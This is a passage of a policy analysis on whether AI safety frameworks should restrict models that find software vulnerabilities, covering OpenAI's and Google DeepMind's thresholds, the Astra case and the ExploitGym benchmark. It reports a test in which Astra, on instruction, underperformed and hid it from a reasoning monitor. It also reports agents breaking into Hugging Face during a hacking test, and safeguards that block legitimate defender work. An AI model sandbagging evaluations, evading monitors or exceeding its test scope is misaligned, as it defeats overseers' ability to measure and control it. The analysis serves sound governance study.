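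OpenAI's December 2025 restatement did not mention discovery. To meet the threshold, a model now had to produce working zero-day exploits that succeed remotely against well-defended systems, or help with serious intrusions. Writing a zero-day exploit still depends on discovering the vulnerability, but discovery alone does not meet the exploit condition. That condition is narrower than the April wording, which doesn't require the vulnerability to be unknown or the exploit to work over a network. The intrusion condition is broader in one respect, because it covers models that assist without automating anything. A list of unpatched flaws in a company's software arguably assists an intrusion into that company, but OpenAI probably meant help during the operation itself, because it wrote of stealth and real-world effects.

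The restatement appeared in a blog post, and OpenAI did not present it as an amendment. When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal compliance document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's April 2025 wording should therefore prevail where the blog post differs. Still, the post is good evidence of what OpenAI had in mind when it began planning for each new model as if it might be High. The post also advertised Aardvark, an OpenAI agent that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches, and promised free scans to some noncommercial open-source projects. OpenAI would probably not have announced Aardvark alongside these plans if it thought discovery alone was the hazard.

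Vulnerability discovery alone also fits poorly with OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. A capability must create a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outcome must be something people could not have achieved with the tools of 2021, and its harms must be immediate or impossible to remedy. People had already been finding flaws with fuzzers for years by 2021, and a maintainer can remedy a flaw by patching it. However, OpenAI applies the criteria to cybersecurity as a whole and does not cite this poor fit as its reason for defining High as it did. Discovery would fit the criteria better if an AI found flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them.

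Outside critics wanted High to apply earlier, but for a different reason. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, called the threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", since an AI might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. A model that repeatedly finds useful flaws for skilled attackers would be an example. The commentary also described this kind of misuse as relatively low-stakes when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is less reassuring for vulnerability discovery than for most misuse, because an attacker can keep a zero-day secret for months and withdrawing the model does not take back the flaws it has already found.

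### Why Critical requires an exploit

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by developing functional exploits or by carrying out an attack, so one that only found flaws in hardened systems would fairly clearly not qualify, however many it found. OpenAI says it fears that one person or group with exploits for all software could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. It also described attacks with new zero-days as generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

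That description quickly became outdated. Given how many vulnerabilities Anthropic alone has reported, unknown flaws are no longer scarce for anyone with a good model. This could support a stricter rule on discovery, since AI has removed a limit that protected everyone. It could also support leaving discovery alone and concentrating on exploits, since any remaining scarcity is in the later steps. OpenAI did not choose between these approaches because it wrote its text before the change.

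OpenAI also released a model that was good at finding zero-days but had not reached Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for security researchers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An attacker could have chained the two to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The model also found serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and the core of another operating system. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so a model could find flaws in some of the world's best-defended software and still be below Critical, at least when people directed the work.

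### OpenAI's account of its legal duties

In its compliance document, OpenAI comes closest to naming discovery as a danger in its own right. The document's entry on cyber offense covers the risk that a model makes large attacks easier or more damaging. Its first example is automated vulnerability discovery, followed by writing exploits, using them and attacking at scale. OpenAI lists these as separate routes to the risk, so a model could contribute to it through discovery without being able to write an exploit.

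However, this leads to an assessment, with no fixed restriction. OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, takes its safeguards into account, and deploys the model if the remaining risk is acceptable. To help with this, it sorts models into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 largely repeats the wording of High, including the phrase "discovery and exploitation", and adds that the model must give substantial help to small organizations. Tier 3 repeats Critical. Discovery is therefore enough to make OpenAI assess a model's cyber risks, but the tiers that inform its deployment decision also include exploitation.

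The document also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A billion dollars is at most a hundredth of the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework, and one serious flaw in widely used software might plausibly cost that much. If an attacker used a model to find the flaw and then wrote the exploit without it, the model might well have contributed materially to the damage. This is the best textual argument for treating discovery as a legally relevant hazard, but the developer only has to manage that risk and doesn't have to withhold every model that finds flaws.

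OpenAI wrote this document to show how it complies with the European and Californian texts, but a regulator would apply the texts themselves. The document is good evidence of how one large developer understands its duties, but it can't settle what either jurisdiction requires of a model that only finds vulnerabilities, or what other developers have to do.

OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such a policy can cover a model that finds flaws well but whose skill at exploiting them is uncertain. The written threshold still requires the ability to exploit flaws, but good results at finding them make that ability harder to rule out.

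### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind, whose models power Big Sleep, bases its rules on Critical Capability Levels. It says these levels identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation, and that it applies some protections before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

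If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind has to prepare safeguards and write a safety case, which a corporate governance body has to approve before general release, according to ConductAtlas, a third-party summary of the framework. A safety case is an argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. This process resembles OpenAI's High level more than its Critical level, because it governs release and doesn't begin with a halt to development. It can also restrict defenders less than a fixed rule would, because the company could argue that a model helps maintainers with little added risk, or that its safeguards stop exploitation but still allow discovery.

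How strictly a demand for evidence is applied depends on who judges the evidence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, praises the new tracked levels and tighter security standard but finds the governance section thin, with limited external accountability. OpenAI's arrangement has much the same weakness. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

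### How Astra reached Critical

On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection against theft, and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. Internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements had to stop.

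Press accounts often conflate this with a two-week pause in training, which OpenAI attributed to a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it secured its research systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, presents the incident and the Astra finding as joint reasons for slowing down, so outsiders cannot cleanly separate their effects.

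The Astra finding did have some effects of its own. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, whereas for other advanced models it required this only in training and testing. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet the new security standard, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety research. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

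This was a partial pause, although the framework prescribes a halt. OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only once a model has reached Critical, and that on August 7 it had merely failed to rule that out, but its own policy of caution treats the two situations alike. A better defense is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and that it did so by writing its new security requirements. If so, the halt can be very short, because the framework sets no minimum period and the company that wants to resume work also decides which safeguards are adequate.

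OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence it published was mainly about exploits:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which gives a model known vulnerabilities and asks for exploits. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.
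- During that second test Astra found two zero-days that nobody had asked for and used them in its attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers.
- Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

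These results show that Astra could exploit the flaws it found. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the condition, which requires exploits of every severity in *many* hardened critical systems without human intervention. The published cases involve browsers and an operating system, and experts led some of the work. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it released. It also described Critical in plain language as finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than no human intervention at all. If OpenAI erred, it erred toward caution. It evidently did not think Astra's skill at finding flaws was enough without the exploits.

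A threshold also works only if the model does its best in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, describes a test in which researchers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behavior reliably. Astra did this on instruction, and its strong results on cyber tests give little reason to suspect that it held back on them. The problem would be worse for a model that appeared to fall just short of a threshold, because failing to produce a crash or a working exploit is weak evidence that a model can't produce one.

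### The limited release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after calling it Critical and 27 days after first saying it could not rule out that rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organizations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Reaching OpenAI's highest cyber threshold therefore delayed a general-purpose model by a few weeks at most, and the Hugging Face break-in caused some of that delay.

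The limits mainly affected security work. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders access later through its vetted-access program, Daybreak. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse more requests. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Other software monitors for misuse that gets past these refusals, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

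OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards would hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex, a user whose task trips the monitor for misbehavior may be able to review the action and continue. A task sent through OpenAI's API simply stops, which matters for an automated tool that scans code overnight. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their software. OpenAI gave no figure for how much defensive work it expected to lose.

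Astra's case shows that the wording of the condition does little on its own to protect defenders. OpenAI restricted the model because it could exploit flaws, but the safeguards also hindered people who only wanted to find and fix them. A discovery trigger would similarly hinder defenders who use weaker models, perhaps including some that OpenAI now releases to everyone.

OpenAI later classified a model made for security work as Critical. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. OpenAI first offered the model to selected members of a program for authorized defenders and planned to extend access to all the program's customers within weeks. Here, too, the trigger determined who could use the model and how soon, while users OpenAI had approved continued the defensive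 work.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite and attributed it to models reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the April 2025 thresholds still stand.

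OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its framework's text. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and prepares safety cases, as Google DeepMind does. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These measures respond largely to what a model might do on its own during training. They do not settle whether a rewritten High threshold would name discovery separately, drop it as OpenAI did in December 2025, or keep the ambiguous phrase "discovery and exploitation".

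## The arguments for and against a discovery trigger

Hardly anyone argues in public for restricting an AI model only because it finds vulnerabilities, so the case for a discovery trigger has to draw on the arguments of people who accept one of its premises but want something else, such as faster patching or a slower release of models that also write exploits. Opponents are easier to find. OpenAI, many security companies and several governments want defenders to look for more flaws, although most also accept limits on who gets the strongest models.

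### Whether unknown flaws are scarce

Serious attackers need flaws that their targets haven't fixed. If they are short of these, a model that finds more helps them even if it can't write an exploit. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a commentary by a member of Xint, whose team hunts for zero-days, comes close to this view. It argues that the race that matters is over "who finds the zero-day" and that the US has no strategy for its defensive side.

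Xint's team says it took an hour to find a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel that could have given an attacker complete control of a machine. The commentary also cites a May 2026 case in which Google stopped a planned mass attack. Google had high confidence that the hackers had used an AI model to both discover and exploit a zero-day, which let them get past two-factor authentication. Attackers evidently want flaws, but the case doesn't show which of the two steps they couldn't have done without AI.

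The Xint author complains that nobody has to test critical software for flaws before using it and that nobody funds the repairs, but doesn't ask for limits on models. By June 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. If a serious kernel flaw takes an hour to find, unknown flaws are scarce only for people without the right tools. The scarcity argument therefore works only if attackers still lack a good model and the rule would keep them from getting one.

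### Discovery as an early warning

A developer that waits until a model can build exploits may have little time to prepare. OpenAI reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, rose from 27 percent to 76 percent between August and November 2025. Setting up identity checks for users or better protection against theft could easily take longer than three months. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it. If models also learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them, a discovery trigger would fire while the developer still had time to prepare.

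The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to want such a margin. A test shows only what a model did under one set of conditions, while the developer needs to know the most it could do. The commentary recommends a "safety buffer", an allowance for what the model might achieve once people learn to get more out of it. This allowance may need to be large, since in Project Naptime the same model did far better once it had suitable tools. The commentary doesn't suggest using discovery as the buffer, but discovery would be a natural choice because Karnofsky's version of these commitments allows an easier task to stand in for the feared one.

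Judging by the history so far, the warning could come very early. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw in October 2024, and OpenAI placed Astra at Critical 23 months later, in September 2026. The comparison is loose, because the two companies built different systems and because models could write some exploits well before Astra. Still, a discovery trigger that fired on Big Sleep would have given developers almost two years to prepare. If it had also limited access, defenders would have lost an easier way to search for flaws over the same period.

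Some people doubt that finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate skills. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, writes that finding a flaw in system code takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. O'Shei, who teaches programming at Université Paris 8, offers no evidence for this. If he is right, skill at discovery is an excellent sign that a model is dangerous, but it gives no advance warning. If the skills are very different, discovery may come earlier but is a poor predictor of exploitation. The early-warning argument therefore works only if skill at discovery reliably predicts skill at exploitation and appears early enough to leave time to act.

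The warning also has to come before the model is widely available. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer that discovers the danger after release can't take the model back. OpenAI co-founder Brockman wrote in *The Defender’s Window* in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind the best. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly says that most assessments put models like Mythos either already in Chinese hands or slightly less than a year away.

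Brockman and CSIS use these estimates to urge defenders to hurry. Someone who favors a discovery trigger could use them to argue for restrictions before release, because afterward it is too late. Both conclusions follow if a few months are valuable, and Anthropic behaves as though they are. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to a small consortium, Project Glasswing, and called for a slower and more cautious approach. But Mythos can exploit flaws as well as find them, so Anthropic's decision is not a precedent for restricting a model that only finds them.

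### What defenders would lose

An attacker needs only one flaw to succeed, so a defender has to worry about all of them. Brockman thinks that every company's old software and neglected systems hide significant flaws, and that defenders "need to find and fix them before attackers do." For CSIS, likewise, the "central imperative" is that defenders can make full use of AI to find, rank and repair vulnerabilities. On this view, a rule that makes discovery harder for everyone harms defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more flaws to find.

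A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. The defender finds and fixes *d* of them, and then an attacker finds *a* of the original 100 at random. The attacker fails only if every flaw they found is one that the defender had fixed, so:

chance that the attacker has a working flaw = 1 − C(*d*, *a*) ÷ C(100, *a*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose that with a good AI model, the defender fixes 90 flaws and the attacker finds five, and that without the model, the defender fixes 45 and the attacker finds one.

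| Who has the model | Flaws the defender fixes | Flaws the attacker finds | Attacker's chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 90 | 5 | 42% |
| Neither | 45 | 1 | 55% |
| Only the attacker | 45 | 5 | 98% |
| Only the defender | 90 | 1 | 10% |

If both sides lose the model, the attacker finds 80 percent fewer vulnerabilities and the defender 50 percent fewer, yet the attacker's chance of success goes up. These numbers are invented, and different numbers could favor a restriction. For example, if the attacker could find nothing without the model, taking it away from everyone would protect the program completely.

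The calculation also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw they find before the attacker arrives. If the defender found 90 flaws and fixed only one, at least one of the attacker's five would almost certainly still work. The defenders' argument therefore depends as much on how quickly they patch as on their access to a model. But the calculation also underestimates the defender's advantage in one respect. Two people using similar models probably find many of the same flaws, so a defender who searches first is likely to fix the ones an attacker would have found.

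### Flaws that exist whether or not anyone finds them

The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* points out that the vulnerabilities in recent alarming reports existed before AI models found them. Many had gone undetected for years, so discovering and patching them "makes the broader system safer." The editorial reports that Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. A restriction would have left those flaws in the software for somebody else to find.

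The case for a discovery trigger depends a good deal on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. In 2026 the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that the editorial says underpins roughly 70 percent of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another security company, Wiz, independently discovered the same flaw and a second one. Keeping the model from Calif would not have kept the flaw secret. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it is consistent with the rise in duplicate bug bounty reports that Google has seen.

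The argument is weaker for flaws that nobody else would have found. Such a flaw does no harm while it stays unknown, but reporting it leads to a patch that attackers can read. The editorial cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and adds that many organizations still take 30 to 60 days to deal with critical flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure company Luta Security, said that patching everything promptly is "not an achievable goal" and wasn't one before these models either. She meant this partly as reassurance, since security teams have always had to choose what to fix. But incomplete patching also means that some discoveries will help attackers target people who never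 install the fix.

### A trigger that every capable model sets off

A condition that requires only that a system can find vulnerabilities is very easy to meet. GPT-4 Turbo could crash small test programs in 2024, and even an ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge final.

In a more recent example, Brockman asked ChatGPT, using the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website, which has fixed pages and little for an attacker to interact with. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, including an insecure version of a common code library and a setting that let anyone forge email from his address. He then had it fix them, which took an hour. Many of the issues probably weren't exploitable on their own, he thought, and some were bad settings rather than software flaws, but a loosely worded trigger would still count them.

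If a trigger fires on every model that programs well, developers can't use it to identify which models need stronger protection, and they could come to treat the response as routine. OpenAI's High threshold already has this problem to some extent, since it covers even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model.

One answer to this objection is to set a harder condition, such as finding a certain number of severe, unknown flaws in well-examined software on a fixed budget. Graded tests can tell strong models apart, at least for a time. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) describes a test by UC Berkeley researchers in which Mythos exploited 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. That test measured exploitation, but researchers could build a similar one for discovery. Either kind can go out of date within months. Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a trigger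 tied to that test would stop distinguishing between models as others caught up. The objection therefore defeats a crude discovery trigger and is a reason to keep revising any other kind.

### Governments and companies that promote the search

Governments have been encouraging the work that a discovery trigger would restrict. The US paid for the AI Cyber Challenge, and later federal statements went further in encouraging such work. The early statements were less specific than people sometimes suggest.

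The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on companies and governments to use AI to protect critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan's reference to "AI-enabled cyberdefensive tools", a phrase that covers catching intruders as well as finding flaws. CSIS quotes a similar promise from the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy to use AI "to detect, divert, and deceive threat actors", which would help against people who are already attacking.

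The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for the government to evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, which Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. But the plan also supports open-weight models and leaves the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer." A federal discovery trigger that blocked such a release would contradict this policy, even though early warning matters most for open-weight models.

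Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, explicitly promotes vulnerability discovery. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury to work with other agencies and volunteer companies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning to avoid duplicate work, "discovers and validates" vulnerabilities, and helps distribute patches. The order also tells the White House budget office to look for existing grant money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection," but it doesn't specify an amount or create a new fund.

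European agencies have used AI models to find software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 software projects by the EU's cybersecurity agency and its incident response team, in which maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they had assessed. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. The fixes blocked attacks the team had already observed, so at least some of this work closed flaws that attackers were already using. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise its products and describes no failures.

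The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been more cautious, judging by Infosecurity Magazine's account. It warned businesses to start planning for a spike in security updates. The Centre was advising them on how to cope with the discoveries, without encouraging or opposing efforts to make them.

OpenAI has the most developed argument for promoting discovery. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." The company wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. It asks governments to give defenders advanced AI and to require developers, model hosts and users to secure the systems they control.

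The window argument assumes that defenders have the better models now and can use them to make repairs before others catch up. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* attributes the urgency to open-weight models, which attackers can already abuse for long operations. The company has backed its position with $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for local governments, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and others. It also sells these services, so it gains from persuading organizations that they need them urgently. Many signatories of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter whose supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Trail of Bits and XBOW, have a similar interest, although their knowledge of the subject makes the letter worth taking seriously.

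Current US policy supports using AI models to find vulnerabilities, so a discovery trigger that stopped this work altogether would conflict with that policy. It would probably also be unpopular with the European agencies that rely on these models. But work with official support may still need rules. Governments fund research on dangerous germs, for example, and also regulate the laboratories that do it.

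### A threshold that leaves the model in use

Executive Order 14409 also contains the best answer to the objection that a trigger must take tools away from defenders. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities." The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Because the test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether finding vulnerabilities would be enough for a model to be covered.

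Designation as a covered model has mild consequences. A developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Elsewhere, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government thus uses the same designation for models it wants to examine and models it wants defenders to have.

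CSIS supports the 30-day review and wants it to focus on dangerous abilities such as offensive cyberattacks. If such a review applied to a model that only found flaws, a hospital's security team might wait an extra month for it. That delay is harmful when attackers are using similar models, but much less harmful than losing the model. The review's weakness is that it is voluntary, so it does nothing about a developer that declines to take part or an open-weight model from abroad.

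### Changing the condition or the consequence

Many people who see merit in both positions would move the condition from discovery to something closer to serious harm, such as exploits that work against hardened targets. OpenAI's December 2025 restatement of High did this. A maintainer can then use a model that can't write exploits to look for missing length checks without meeting the condition, but any warning that discovery would have provided is lost.

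A condition based on hardened targets also has a gap, because many attacks hit targets that aren't hardened. Cleaveland cites a 2026 ransomware attack on Canvas, educational software used by more than 8,000 schools and colleges. The attack disrupted classes for 30 million users. She doesn't attribute it to AI, but it shows how much damage one flaw in an ordinary product can do. A model might find such a flaw long before it could defeat a well-protected browser.

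Scale is another possible trigger, because a model that finds thousands of flaws is a different kind of danger from one that finds one a month. But scale depends on the user's budget as well as on the model. The Times Leader editorial reports that a Microsoft tool took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel. At that price, checking 10,000 suspected flaws would cost $36,000, which a software company or a criminal group could afford. A scale trigger would therefore have to specify a budget, which the developer would have to lower as prices fell.

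The alternative is to keep discovery as the condition and vary the consequence by user. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program works roughly this way, although OpenAI didn't create it as a discovery trigger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that users who prove their identity get fewer refusals on approved work, including vulnerability research. Those who also establish that they are defenders can apply for a more permissive model. OpenAI may limit use of that model by customers who don't let the company keep records of their requests, so some defenders have to accept monitoring to get more help. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) adds that the company wants to be able to tighten or revoke access if it detects misuse.

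Supporters of verified access disagree about how many people should get it. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that such help shouldn't go only to "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies." Anthropic at first preferred a much smaller group for Mythos. O'Shei accepts that limiting access gains time, but he worries that independent maintainers may be overwhelmed with reports from companies that have the model, while having no access themselves. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported a similar complaint from Europe, because almost all the institutions with access to Mythos in May 2026 were American. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that OpenAI's plan to reach hospitals and schools through outside security providers makes those providers responsible for more of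 the oversight.

Verified access is meant to produce the situation in the last row of the table, where only the defender has the model and the attacker's chance falls to 10 percent. If the checks keep out defenders and attackers have another model, the result is closer to the second-to-last row, where the chance is 98 percent.

### Three factual disputes

People with the same aims can still disagree about a discovery trigger because they disagree about the facts. They dispute, for example, whether a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities without being nearly as good at exploiting them. If it can't, a trigger on exploitation would cover almost the same models as a discovery trigger, so the choice between them would matter little. If it can, a discovery trigger would restrict models that are useful to defenders and of limited use to most attackers.

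People also disagree about whether defenders or attackers act first on a finding. The case for wide access is strong if maintainers fix most flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers can exploit them, but much weaker if AI produces reports faster than anyone can deal with them.

Finally, the two sides disagree about whether restrictions hinder attackers. A developer can refuse requests and check identities, but these measures may barely affect an attacker with a stolen account or a good open-weight model. Meanwhile, an honest maintainer who can't pass the identity check loses access to the tool.

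## Whether finding a flaw can be separated from exploiting it

Tests can measure a model's skill at confirming vulnerabilities separately from its skill at exploiting them, and several 2026 models were far better at confirming. A rule triggered only by exploitation could have excluded those models, but not for long, because exploitation improved quickly. Such a rule would also have affected defenders, who sometimes build exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

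### From a crash to control

A photo that crashes a photo-processing library is already part of an exploit, because it gets past the library's earlier checks and carries data the sender chose to the faulty line of code. An attacker needs that photo or a similar one.

The attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the program, which may be impossible if the long caption overwrites nothing useful. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker gradually gaining power, from corrupting a few bytes to reading or changing memory at will and finally running code.

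Standard defenses make flaws harder to exploit. Operating systems load a program at random addresses, so an attacker can't know in advance where its code and data are. Some programs keep a secret value beside important data and stop if that value changes.

Crashing a program through a memory error is clearly distinct from exploiting the error, but confirming many website flaws is hard to separate from exploiting them, as XBOW's test for cross-site scripting showed. Likewise, the surest way to confirm that an online shop lets customers pay nothing is to check out for zero dollars.

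Defenders also have reasons to build an exploit after finding a crash. Wang and colleagues point out that exploitation helps defenders judge a flaw's severity, decide which patches come first and check whether a defense works. These uses matter more as models find more flaws. In October 2026 OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found more possible flaws than its researchers could review by hand. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI found that the hard part was working out which flaws were real, what an attacker could do with them and which ones the maintainers should see first. Exploits helped answer those questions.

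### CyberGym and ExploitGym

Early benchmarks of exploitation were small. BountyBench, from 2025, had 40 tasks, all in ordinary application software. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, but CyberMaterial describes it as a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, which is a different skill from exploiting them. A high CyberGym score is good evidence that a model can confirm a flaw, but weaker evidence that it can find one nobody has described.

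ExploitGym, the Berkeley-led test on which Mythos exploited 157 of 898 flaws, starts where CyberGym stops. An agent receives a program's source code, a description of a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit. The target holds a secret string that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs (mostly from CyberGym's collection), 185 are in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

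Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with standard defenses off. They then repeated the successful ones with defenses on:

| Model | Flaws exploited, defenses off | Still exploited, defenses on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

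Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Wang and colleagues had it write triggering inputs for the flaws they had collected without one, because it had done well at this on CyberGym. But when it received a triggering input and had to build an exploit, it succeeded on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks. A maintainer could therefore have used it to confirm flaws, even though it would have given an attacker few exploits.

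Mythos Preview, from the same developer, exploited ten times as many. Anthropic reports that its engineers, some with no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. With a model like this, a user can find an unknown flaw and get an exploit for it in a single request.

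A low ExploitGym score doesn't establish that a model is safe. An unknown number of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored lower, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. The time limit also affected scores. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept succeeding on new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped making progress after 30 minutes.

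### How the gap changed in 2026

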